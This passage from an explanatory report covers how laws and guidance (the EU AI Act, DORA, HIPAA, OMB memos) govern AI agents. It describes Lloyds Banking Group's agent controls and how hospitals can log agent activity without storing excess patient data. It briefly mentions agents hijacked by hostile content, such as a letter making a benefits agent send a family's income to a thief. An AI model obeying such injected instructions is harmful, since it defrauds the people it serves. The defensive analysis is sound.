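The act covers agents only if they are put on the market as products. It doesn't apply to an agent that a bank writes only for its own staff, although DORA does. The act also covers online services only where they are part of a product, so some agents that customers use entirely through a website may fall outside it.

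### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU AI Act applies across all these sectors, and its strictest general requirements cover "high-risk" uses. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them throughout their lifecycle against attacks such as poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and theft of confidential information. The systems must also record events automatically and allow effective human oversight.

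These duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. It moved them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices. The ESAs note that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including cybersecurity.

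Even after those dates, many agents will fall outside the high-risk category. An agent that decides whether someone qualifies for a benefit counts as high-risk, but one that only updates claimants' bank details probably doesn't, because it doesn't assess eligibility. A hostile letter could still make the second agent send a family's income to a thief. In finance, the credit-scoring category expressly excludes fraud-detection systems, even though they may be able to block a customer's payments.

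### Who must do what

The table summarises the rules. "Deployment" includes buying a system and connecting it to others.

| Rule | Who it binds | Law or guidance | Status in late 2026 | Lifecycle stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury's financial AI framework | Nobody; written for financial firms and suppliers | Guidance | Published February 2026 | All |
| OCC framework | Nobody; written for examiners of national banks | Guidance | Published November 2026 | Deployment, operation, recovery |
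| DORA | EU financial firms; critical suppliers face direct oversight | Law | In force, applied since January 2025 | Deployment, operation, recovery, leaving a supplier |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Law | In force; revision proposed January 2025 | Any stage that uses patient records, including disposal |
| FDA device cybersecurity | Makers of connected medical devices | Law, explained by guidance | In force since 2023 | Design to end of support |
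| Health Sector Coordinating Council guides | Nobody | Guidance | Series announced for 2026 | Device design, deployment, operation |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Binding instruction | Issued April 2025 | Testing, deployment, operation, ending non-compliant uses |
| OMB M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Binding instruction | Issued April 2025 | Use of agency data in training; purchase to end of contract |
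| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | Government programme with a basis in law | Operating | Deployment, operation |
| Australia's agentic AI addendum | Australian Government agencies | Government standard | Published | Design, including controls for operation |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Nobody; written for model developers and buyers | Guidance | Published July 2024 | Data, training, testing, integration |
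| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of digital products in the EU | Law | Reporting from September 2026; most duties from December 2027 | Design, release, updates, data removal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Law | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Data, design, testing, operation |

### How Lloyds Banking Group organises its agents

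Banks have to turn these overlapping rules into a working routine. Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank with about 23 million customers, described its routine at a conference session that Infosecurity Magazine reported. The speakers were Manija Poulatova, the bank's director of security engineering and operations, and Kirsty Montignani, its head of security data and AI. This is the bank's own account, and the article includes no outside audit of how well the programme works.

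Lloyds keeps all its agents in one internal "marketplace", which serves as a register and a place to apply controls. A team with different kinds of expertise works on each use, and the agent goes live only when every accountable owner is satisfied that the team has dealt with the risks. The bank then monitors the agent as it runs. Its strategy also covers decommissioning, but the speakers did not explain how the bank removes an agent's credentials or memory.

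Shared approval stops a business team from releasing an agent over the security team's objections. But it can also lead everyone to assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, so each owner needs a specific question to answer. One might confirm which accounts the agent can open, and another might confirm how to stop it.

Lloyds also restricts agents to signed tools and doesn't let them create new ones. A signature can reveal tampering with a tool, but preventing an agent from using a genuine payment tool to pay the wrong person still requires a limit in the payment system.

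Poulatova said that identity was the biggest question about agents and "really hard to answer". Lloyds doesn't simply copy an employee's identity for an agent, because it wants to contain a misbehaving agent and study its behaviour separately. It is testing approaches from both Microsoft and Google because no single supplier covers everything. A small hospital, with far fewer specialists than Lloyds, shouldn't assume that it can buy a complete solution.

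Montignani described the bank's main AI projects as low-risk, with early priorities including investments, pensions and customer support. The agents' actions may be low-risk, but pension records are sensitive, so the programme seems to go further than the Five Eyes agencies' literal advice. She also said the bank had seen "evidence of agent hijack". The article doesn't specify whether this happened in a test or in normal use, how many agents were involved, or whether anything was lost.

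### Keeping logs without keeping every patient's record

Lloyds' systems generate about seven billion logs a year. Logs help investigators, but they can also become another store of confidential data, so the duty to keep an audit trail can conflict with the duty to limit stored personal information.

Suppose a European hospital uses an agent to prepare referrals. The agent opens a patient's record, then calls the model 20 more times to finish the task. As in the Codex example, the harness sends the whole prompt each time, including the record. If the hospital logs every prompt in full, it stores 20 copies of the record for each referral. At 500 referrals a day, it would store 3.65 million copies a year.

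The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a hospital to process only the personal data it needs and to keep that data no longer than necessary. If its AI agent counts as high-risk, the AI Act will require the hospital to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The hospital can more easily meet both duties because the AI Act requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of every prompt.

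The hospital should first limit what the agent can read. If a referral needs only the last two test results, the records system can supply those and withhold the rest of the history. The log then contains less patient data, and a successful attack can expose less of it.

A hospital can log a reference to each record instead of its contents. An entry would show the agent, the clinician it was working for, the record's number and version, the tool call and whether the system allowed it. An investigator with permission could then look up the version the agent saw, provided the records system keeps old versions. A reference isn't enough for a web page or email that nobody else has saved. The hospital should keep a copy of that text, since it may contain the attack.

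If the hospital needs to store some text in full, it can save each new passage once instead of with every prompt. In the example, this would reduce the number of copies from 3.65 million to 182,500. The hospital can encrypt these copies, let only investigators open them and record each time someone does. Replacing names with codes also helps, but under the GDPR the data is still personal if someone can link it back to the patient.

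The hospital also has to decide when to delete its records. It could keep the short record of actions for years. Deleting the full text after 30 days, unless someone reports an incident, would have been too early for the Medicare breach, which may have gone unnoticed for 54 days, or the false police tip, which took 72. A better compromise would be to keep outside material and disputed transactions for six months, and routine patient text for much less. The hospital should then run a mock investigation to check whether the remaining records can explain what an agent did.

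American hospitals face a similar conflict. HIPAA requires them to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but doesn't set one retention period for all such logs. A separate HIPAA rule limits many uses of patient data to the minimum necessary. It makes an exception when a clinician requests records for treatment, but not when an engineer reads an agent's log, so the hospital must justify the engineer's access separately, even if the doctor was entitled to see the original record.
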